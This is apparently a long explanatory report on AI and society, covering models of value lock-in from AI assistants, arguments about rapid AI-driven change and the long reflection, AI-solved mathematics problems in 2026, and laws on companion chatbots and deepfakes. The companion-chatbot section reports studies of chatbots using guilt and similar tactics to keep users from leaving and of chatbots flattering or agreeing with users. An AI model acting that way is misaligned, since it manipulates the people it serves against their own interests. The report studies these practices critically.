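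The table gives the size of the effect, calculated from the equations with the default settings and without the random changes.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Delay under steady change | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a shock | Gap left after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 45 | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 97 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 286 | 37% |

The strongly influenced group is slow to adapt, although Tomašev and colleagues describe it as trapped. They prove in an appendix that the effect of any single shock eventually fades away, as long as all the strengths are above zero. Norms can freeze if the assistant stops learning (λ = 0). If α is 0.5 in that case, people move only 9% of the way to the new conditions and stay there. Norms also freeze if people see the world entirely through their assistants, because experience then no longer corrects them.

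A company could also give every assistant the same fixed values. If the company's values shape the assistant's picture as strongly as the user's do, then at the default settings people end up halfway between the company's values and the values that would suit them. This is closer to lock-in than the shock experiment, because the assistants keep pulling people toward the company's values.

In another version of the model, conditions partly follow what people already value, as laws follow public opinion. When people's values change slowly, institutions also change slowly, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to opinion as strongly as individuals respond to experience, society keeps changing, but at half its potential speed when there is no AI influence, a third when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5.

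Norms keep changing when the assistant's influence is weak or it updates quickly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building assistants that reduce their influence and learn faster whenever a user's values are poorly suited to present conditions. Such an assistant would need to know which values suit those conditions, and people in a society often disagree about that. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

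The model also treats every move towards *E* as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a country were sliding into persecution, people anchored to their old values might behave better than their neighbours. Nobody has measured α in real life or worked out how many days a step represents. In the main version, the assistant's pull does not depend on use, so it affects even people who have given up their assistants. The assistant in that version also never tells users anything new, whereas the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment probably narrowed disagreement by giving users new information. The model helps identify what to measure, especially how fast assistants update, but it can't show that norms are slowing down.

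### Users and chatbots that learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one AI learns from all its users. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot what she believes, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When the new version repeats the belief to her, she takes this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot learned it partly from her. She becomes more certain, and the chatbot learns from that too.

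In the mathematical version, people estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations and from what the AI tells them. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *h* the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. If *n* × *a* × *h* is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the beliefs that the AI repeats back to people build up faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens even if *a* and *h* are only slightly above 0.1.

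That threshold looks alarmingly low for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people and systems tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The people in the model also never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their views. The result is about factual questions, where "false" has a clear meaning, so it applies to moral questions only as a warning about unjustified certainty.

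The team then simulated 100 people discussing four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future young people. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the people and the authority they consulted, which based its views on theirs. Opinions started out divided and ended up bunched near one extreme. This happened on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. But the simulated people were copies of one language model following instructions about how much to trust an authority. Real people have friends, interests and experiences that might make their opinions harder to change.

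Only the third part of the work used data from real people. A public website recorded 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year in 2023 and 2024. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied those concepts were over time, and whether the trend in variety bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the switching date would suggest that the new version caused it.

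On the team's main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with data. The other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

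The topics people raise with a model are also an imperfect measure of their opinions. People might raise fewer moral topics with a new version because it is better at programming and they use it for that, and two users can discuss the same topic from opposite sides. A company could properly test the hypothesis by giving randomly chosen users a model trained on recent conversations, giving others a model that was not, and tracking both groups' opinions over months.

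### A century of progress in ten years

A society might have time to notice gradual lock-in and respond. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse worry that there may not be time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, they ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 had arrived within ten years.

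In this version of history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

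MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster change would alter the course of history because human deliberation and institutions would not speed up to match. People cannot learn, discuss or change their minds ten times faster, elections follow fixed schedules, and societies have often learned from mistakes over whole lifetimes. They compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but some decisions will arise before trustworthy advisers exist. Others, such as agreements to share power, have to be made before the acceleration starts.

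Their argument that this could happen starts with research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year AI companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and models become about ten times cheaper to run. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, which they think is likely within two decades, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate.

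Making a century of progress in ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers duplicate each other's work. The estimate rises to 10,000 times to allow for experiments that cannot be hurried. Even in the cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold a year and reaches about ten million times its starting level by the end of the decade.

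The margin is so wide that moderate errors in the growth rates would not matter. The conclusion depends more on the assumptions that AI will be able to do nearly all the thinking involved in research and that a huge amount of thinking can make up for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations. They add that only average progress counts, so medicine could stand still if mathematics and computer science advanced quickly. But a century of progress in mathematics within ten years would not put the same pressure on governments as the bombs, wars and new states in their story.

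Kapoor and colleagues' argument about organisations applies here too, since inventions that hospitals and factories adopt slowly would change society slowly. The clearest sign of acceleration so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That is well short of tenfold, and it comes from the field where AI is easiest to use. The claim that people would not keep up is much better supported, because it rests on familiar facts about people and institutions. Even a threefold acceleration would leave them less time for each decision.

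### Why a choice might not wear off

The effects of most choices fade as empires fall and children reject their parents' beliefs. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this pattern could end because technology may remove the limits it depends on. Rulers die, cannot decide what the next generation will value, and cannot make institutions follow their wishes for ever.

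He borrows a definition of value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens at a given moment if powerful people or systems could have ended up with many different values before it, but only a much narrower range after it. By this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and a locked-in society could still change in many ways.

MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. He imagines a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of robotic police and soldiers, and stores copies in several places. As newer systems learn and change, officials reload the original to check that the newer ones still follow the constitution. He compares this to being able to ask James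 Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely, as digital copies or through medicine, or design successors who never want to rebel.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality keeps values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change, and that software that could last forever keeps needing repair. Reloading an original copy of an AGI would partly answer this objection, because the copy provides a fixed standard that no city has. But an old AGI would struggle with situations its makers never imagined, just as James Madison would struggle to apply the US Constitution to social media. Someone, or some system, would also have to keep treating the AGI's answers as final.

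MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be. He offers this as his own view and does not calculate it from data.

A choice can last for generations without any of this machinery. Forethought notes that early decisions about technical standards and law still shape the internet. One was Section 230, an American law from 1996 that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it before today's social networks existed, and 30 years later courts still apply it to them. But Congress can still amend it, so it is better evidence that early choices can last for decades than that they can become permanent.

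### The long reflection

One response to the risk that hurried choices become permanent is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MichaelA (2020) collected MacAskill's earlier interview remarks in *Quotes about the long reflection* and later added passages from Ord's book in the comments.

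MacAskill argues from past moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors that their descendants will find just as shocking. Settling other star systems or adopting a permanent world constitution could spread those errors or make them last. Since civilisation might survive for billions of years, taking a few centuries to think first would be a comparatively short delay. Proposals for how long to reflect range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill once suggested in an interview.

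Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then keep as many options open as possible while people debated. Ord does not expect ordinary life to stop during this period, which he compares to the Renaissance. Before each irreversible step, people would need only enough confidence in the general direction, not a complete theory of value. MacAskill would let AI supply arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He says that simply telling an AI to work out what is right and do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

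Many critics doubt that anyone could enforce a long reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that small, connected choices often add up within decades to changes that would cost too much to undo. For example, no one decided to rebuild whole cities around cars, but reversing that now would be enormously expensive. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government.

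When a reader raised the problem of enforcement in 2020, MichaelA replied that the long reflection would only rule out actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. That makes the task smaller, but it does not deal with changes like the spread of cars, where each step looks harmless. MichaelA also admits that probably nobody has a detailed plan for stopping countries or groups from acting alone, and suggests that a civilisation safe enough to begin reflecting would probably have found one. Even if so, this does not explain how to become that safe. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the related objection that eliminating the risk of extinction would itself require irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform, on matters such as global governance.

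Another objection is that the long reflection would itself entrench someone's values. Hanson thinks people who grew up in an unchanging world of debate would come to see it as ideal, and that a small group could keep it going forever if ending it required a broad consensus. Ord suggests delaying the most drastic options or requiring a large supermajority for them, and making commitments that, like a constitution, are hard but not impossible to overturn. These rules would protect against rash decisions, but a supermajority requirement would also give a minority the veto Hanson fears.

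MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. He argues that without any limits, the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the rest. Hanson answers that an authority strong enough to restrain them could impose its own values, probably sooner than competition would produce a single winner. Neither has evidence spanning centuries, so their disagreement depends largely on whether they fear rivalry or central power more.

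*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* questions whether a long period of reflection would improve moral judgement. The essay argues that practical problems teach people to reason carefully and expose ideas that do not work. Without growth, people might put their effort into fighting over shares of what already exists, using moral arguments as weapons. Changes in attitudes towards same-sex couples offer some support for the view that people learn from practical experience. Many people came to accept such couples after a friend or relative came out, and abstract debate would not have replaced that experience. A comment on the essay adds that people in a safe and comfortable world might never develop the moral commitment that comes from facing urgent injustice.

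MacAskill does want political experiments, cultural diversity and fairly free migration, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. The essay argues that this conflicts with his suggestion of international limits on how populous a country may become, so that none can conquer the others. Those limits might stop people moving to where they most want to live. However, the essay's picture of a society without growth is its own interpretation, and Ord expects progress in most areas to continue. A period of reflection that allowed growth and experiment would answer much of this objection, but it would also allow more of the gradual, irreversible change that Hanson says nobody could prevent.

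Even a workable long reflection would begin only once humanity was safe, after many of the decisions about AI that prompted the idea had been made. *The Long (Self-)Correction* therefore puts the slow work first, arguing that people are not ready to build extremely powerful AI because they lack a workable moral framework and misjudge their own competence, and that correcting these flaws will take a long time. That would mean holding back now, while companies and governments are competing. Practical plans to gain time usually involve far less restraint.

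## Mathematics in 2026: solving problems and understanding them

Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. Research mathematicians had to work out what they wanted from their subject while this was happening. They were better placed to do so than people in most professions, because they largely agree on what counts as a proof and already had journals, an international union and a habit of arguing in public.

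### The problems AI solved

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about *n* points on a flat surface. Erdős believed that however the points were arranged, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only barely faster than *n*. The model proved that some arrangements have many more such pairs, at least *n*^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

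On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a newer model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a company post of 21 September, the model had begun training only on 28 August, and its progress surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

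A much larger release followed on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that OpenAI had sorted the papers into 372 groups and given the model about 4,000 problems. One paper proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that if a person had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is the highest prize in mathematics.

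Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge put a four-page note on his website and published a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A computer can therefore confirm the theorem even if no person has read the proof.

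By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). That figure is hard to interpret because authors who disclose nothing may still have used AI, and a disclosure can cover anything from a search for references to an entire proof. The computer scientist William Kretschmer, for example, opens an essay by disclosing that he used a model to check facts and recall words, but that he wrote all the text himself.

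### Why the Fields medallists objected

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, posted it on his blog. He had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

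The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, that AI could speed up "genuine mathematical study and understanding", and that their profession will have to adapt. But they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they regard solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost always found a new idea on the way. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A solved problem was therefore a reliable sign that people understood more than before. If a company trains a model to solve problems directly, the model can produce solutions without adding to what people understand. Solved problems then become a less reliable sign of understanding, as exam results do when a school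 teaches pupils only how to pass.

The medallists also worry about students, whose supervisors often suggest problems mainly to build their skills. Gowers (2026) disagrees with part of the declaration, but in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* he gives an example of such learning from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that the same procedure always ends in a constant, which for *n*th powers is 1 × 2 × ... × *n*. He got no closer to a proof, but the work helped him understand the topic much better when a teacher later covered it, a benefit that a child who asked a model for the proof would have missed.

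The declaration says only that mathematicians, AI companies and society must address the issues urgently. It proposes no pause and no rules for companies, which gave the companies no specific request to accept or refuse. That probably also made it easy to support, and more than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

Some critics thought the medallists flattered their own profession. The computational biologist Lior Pachter agrees with the medallists about AI companies, but in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) he denies that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes. He also notes that the medallists criticise rushed announcements in a text they rushed out themselves. Tao had already admitted the rush and regretted that there was no time for wider consultation. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, but it doesn't refute the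 argument about proxies, because a value can be worth protecting even when people fail to live up to it.

### Whether understanding can follow a proof

Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he doubts that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while for others understanding is a way to solve problems, and he thinks the subject has benefited from having both. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Language models have also removed one of the main reasons for his own group's work in Cambridge, which studied how people find proofs so that computers could learn to do the same.

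Other mathematicians argue that people can study a proof after a machine has found it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this case in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. He points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, takes up thousands of pages by many authors, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way. He works for an AI developer, but András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the same blog. Juhász says he fears for his job, but he thinks mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand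 mathematics without keeping problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

The aftermath of the May result supports them. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the model's bound and gave an explicit value for the exponent, which required him to understand the proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his own favourite techniques in two of the October solutions. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer was "stunned" to see it used on two such different problems, and he learned something about the reach of his own idea.

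However, both men were already experts on the ideas involved, and each dealt with only one or two proofs, whereas the October release covered most areas of mathematics at once. Whether understanding catches up will depend on how many specialists are willing to spend months on results someone else has already announced. Universities have usually given more credit for proving a theorem than for explaining one.

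If understanding does not catch up, the loss may go beyond the pleasure of knowing why something is true. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that without understanding, people cannot work out what they need to ask. An engineer who receives a correct answer to the wrong question may never notice. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work that a quick solution leaves for later. If Cohn is right, even a society that cared only about useful answers would still need people who understood the mathematics.

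### Who counts as the author

The author of a mathematical paper traditionally gets credit for the result and is responsible for any mistakes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) calls on mathematicians to keep both the credit and the responsibility with people. It also points out that AI models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they draw on, so naming a model as the author could hide earlier mathematicians' contributions.

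According to Quanta's November article, OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. A company can correct or withdraw a faulty paper, but readers can't tell from its name which person, if any, understands the argument. Listing Claude is more open about where the proof came from, but a model has no career or reputation to lose, and that risk is much of why human authors have been careful.

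Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. In reply, Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends human authorship as a political position rather than deriving it from the concept of an author. This seems the stronger defence. Authorship helps decide who gets jobs and grants, so mathematicians can reasonably ask what would happen to their profession if companies or models received much of the credit.

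Computational Complexity proposes a compromise in which a model counts as a tool once its developer releases it. Researchers who used it would disclose its role without naming the developer as an author. The rule is simple, but it would make authorship depend on access. A company could be listed as an author of a proof its model produced before release, while someone who obtained the same proof from the same model after release could be listed as its sole author.

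The dispute would matter less if careers depended less on lists of papers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, find the growth of knowledge "extremely exciting" but want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on being first and on publication records. They want universities to judge people more by their talks, discussions, mentoring and performance in oral examinations, where it is easier to see what someone understands.

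### What the mathematicians' deliberation changed

The Leiden Declaration came out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 people from ten countries. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the text and collecting comments. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Gizmodo that the group published it only after reaching full consensus, a process that "tested everyone's patience". The International Mathematical Union, the profession's main global body, endorsed the declaration, which had 4,440 signatories by a later count on its website.

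At the recent pace, AI capability doubles twice in eight months, and parts of the Leiden text aged quickly. The first threat it lists is that AI produces convincing proofs that may be wrong. Three months later, the Fields medallists began from the premise that AI was solving major problems. But the Leiden advice on disclosing AI use and citing earlier work was still useful, because it did not depend on how good the models were. The medallists took only about a week to agree on their text, which was up to date but much less specific.

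OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has no power over any company. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members signed nothing restricting their public statements apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

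AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September, eight days after its launch, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. AGMAI expected the companies to continue, so it also advised them on how to publish their results and asked them to help pay for the work of understanding them. OpenAI's large release came a week later. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined its contents in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

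| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published them for 10 of the 372 problems |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Posted the papers in its own online repository |

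OpenAI thus followed some of the advice but ignored some of the easiest parts, such as publishing the prompt. The comparison cannot show how much AGMAI achieved, because OpenAI may have planned the Lean proofs anyway. The companies also kept pursuing famous problems. Ten weeks after the medallists complained of solutions "announced in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup", Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages.

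A dispute among students at the California Institute of Technology had a clearer effect. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems for 40 hours. Anthropic offered a million dollars' worth of computing, and OpenAI matched it. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event, fearing that it would produce a flood of poor mathematics and that companies would take credit for students' work. Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov then got organisers and critics to talk. Mayla Ward, a graduate student and one of the critics, suggested looking for new proofs of old results, and the organisers agreed. One candidate is a result whose 1963 proof fills an entire journal issue. Under the new plan, some teams would spend two months after the event writing up their work with mentors.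 OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organisers parted ways, and a trading firm and a non-profit led by Tao replaced them as sponsors.

The two sides announced the new format in late September, about a month after the students launched their website. This was small-scale public deliberation, and it worked partly because the organisers could change the event themselves. No mathematician has such control over what OpenAI or Anthropic does with an unreleased model.

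Journals and universities have moved more slowly. Scientific American reported that editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could check. In late October, Kretschmer was still urging journals and conferences to make detailed AI disclosures compulsory (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). That month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records their view that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing rapidly and that academic incentives must change too. They urged departments to start revising how they review and hire, but warned that this could mean more work for staff. If departments come to give more weight to explanation and less to being first, mathematicians will at least have debated this technomoral change openly.

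Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games had less institutional support than mathematicians. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game, but by October 2026 people were using AI to do the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026). On 15 October, the people who ran decomp.dev, a site for this community, announced that they were closing it because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the task suits AI because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original game, much as Lean can check a proof. People may now reconstruct the source code of more games than ever. But many volunteers probably valued the slow shared effort itself, and they had no salaries, students or journals to keep them together while they looked for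 another reason to meet.

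## Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes: how fast the law responded

Mathematicians could argue about AI through their own journals, conferences and petitions. Teenagers who confide in chatbots and women whose photographs strangers turn into pornography have no such channels, so they depend mostly on lawmakers. Legislators have now written rules on companion chatbots and on sexual deepfakes. The dates show how long each set of rules took, and the two sets differ greatly in what they require.

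### Chatbots people use for company

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to mainly for company. The definition in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Replika, which opened to the public in November 2017, gives each user a customisable friend or partner. Character.AI, which opened in September 2022, lets people talk to characters created by other users. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company.

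Companion apps remember personal details, reply at any hour and often message users who have been away. Like other chatbots, they tend to agree with people. Some also try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

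The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, but only 9% used Character.AI. It also found that 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which would amount to more than two million American teenagers. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Its respondents could count a general assistant as a companion if they talked to it like a friend, which probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys.

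### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

De Freitas also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), which found that a short chat with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In one experiment, people who chatted daily for a week felt less lonely after each chat. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason. A week is too short to show whether someone who gets this relief every evening makes fewer friends over a year.

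A longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), was less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The participants who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

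For a 2024 paper in *npj Mental Health Research*, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and missed people who had tried Replika and stopped using it, but it would be wrong to dismiss 30 such reports.

All three teams studied adults, but the new laws mostly concern children. Legislators therefore had little direct evidence about the children they were trying to protect and relied heavily on a few terrible cases.

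### The lawsuits and the first companion laws

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In August 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died. OpenAI has denied responsibility. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a family in Colorado whose daughter began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing does not prove that a chatbot caused any of these deaths, because a teenager already in distress may turn to one. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases, including the one in Florida, so no jury will decide what caused the deaths in those cases.

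Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 13 months after the Florida lawsuit. OpenAI had added parental controls to ChatGPT that September. Companies can make such changes within weeks but can also reverse them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test the chatbots, make money from users' attention and protect children. The FTC can demand this information to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry did not itself require companies to change their products.

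New York's law, the earliest in the United States specifically for companion chatbots, took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's SB 243 as the first such law with protections designed for minors. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* dates the bill's proposal to 30 January 2025. The governor signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

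SB 243 requires every operator to publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

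In July 2025, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). Legislators later removed that requirement. They also replaced independent audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, and Legislature staff said the bill lost some of its support as a result. The weakened bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1.

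The final law thus leaves out the practice that De Freitas measured. It also gives operators a reason to avoid finding out which users are children, since some of the duties apply only when they know. Ibrahim and colleagues found that labeling flattering chatbots did little to change the chatbots' influence on adults, so a reminder every three hours may not achieve much either.

In October 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify every user's age. It has not become law. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a broader package on children's online safety, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the Senate had different versions of some of the measures. Some senators called the House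 package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Senators introduced two more bills on chatbots and children in June and July.

Meanwhile, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill to ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The bill then needed the governor's signature. McQue found that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write state bills while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

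### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok scandal

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Euronews (2026) traces the popularity of "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude, to the same year. At first, making a convincing fake took some skill and many pictures of the victim, but modern apps need only one photograph and a few seconds.

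Virginia acted early, extending its law against sharing intimate images without consent to cover fake ones in July 2019. Federal law took much longer. In October 2023, girls at high schools in New Jersey and Texas discovered that boys had made fake nudes of them, and some of the girls and their parents began to campaign. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

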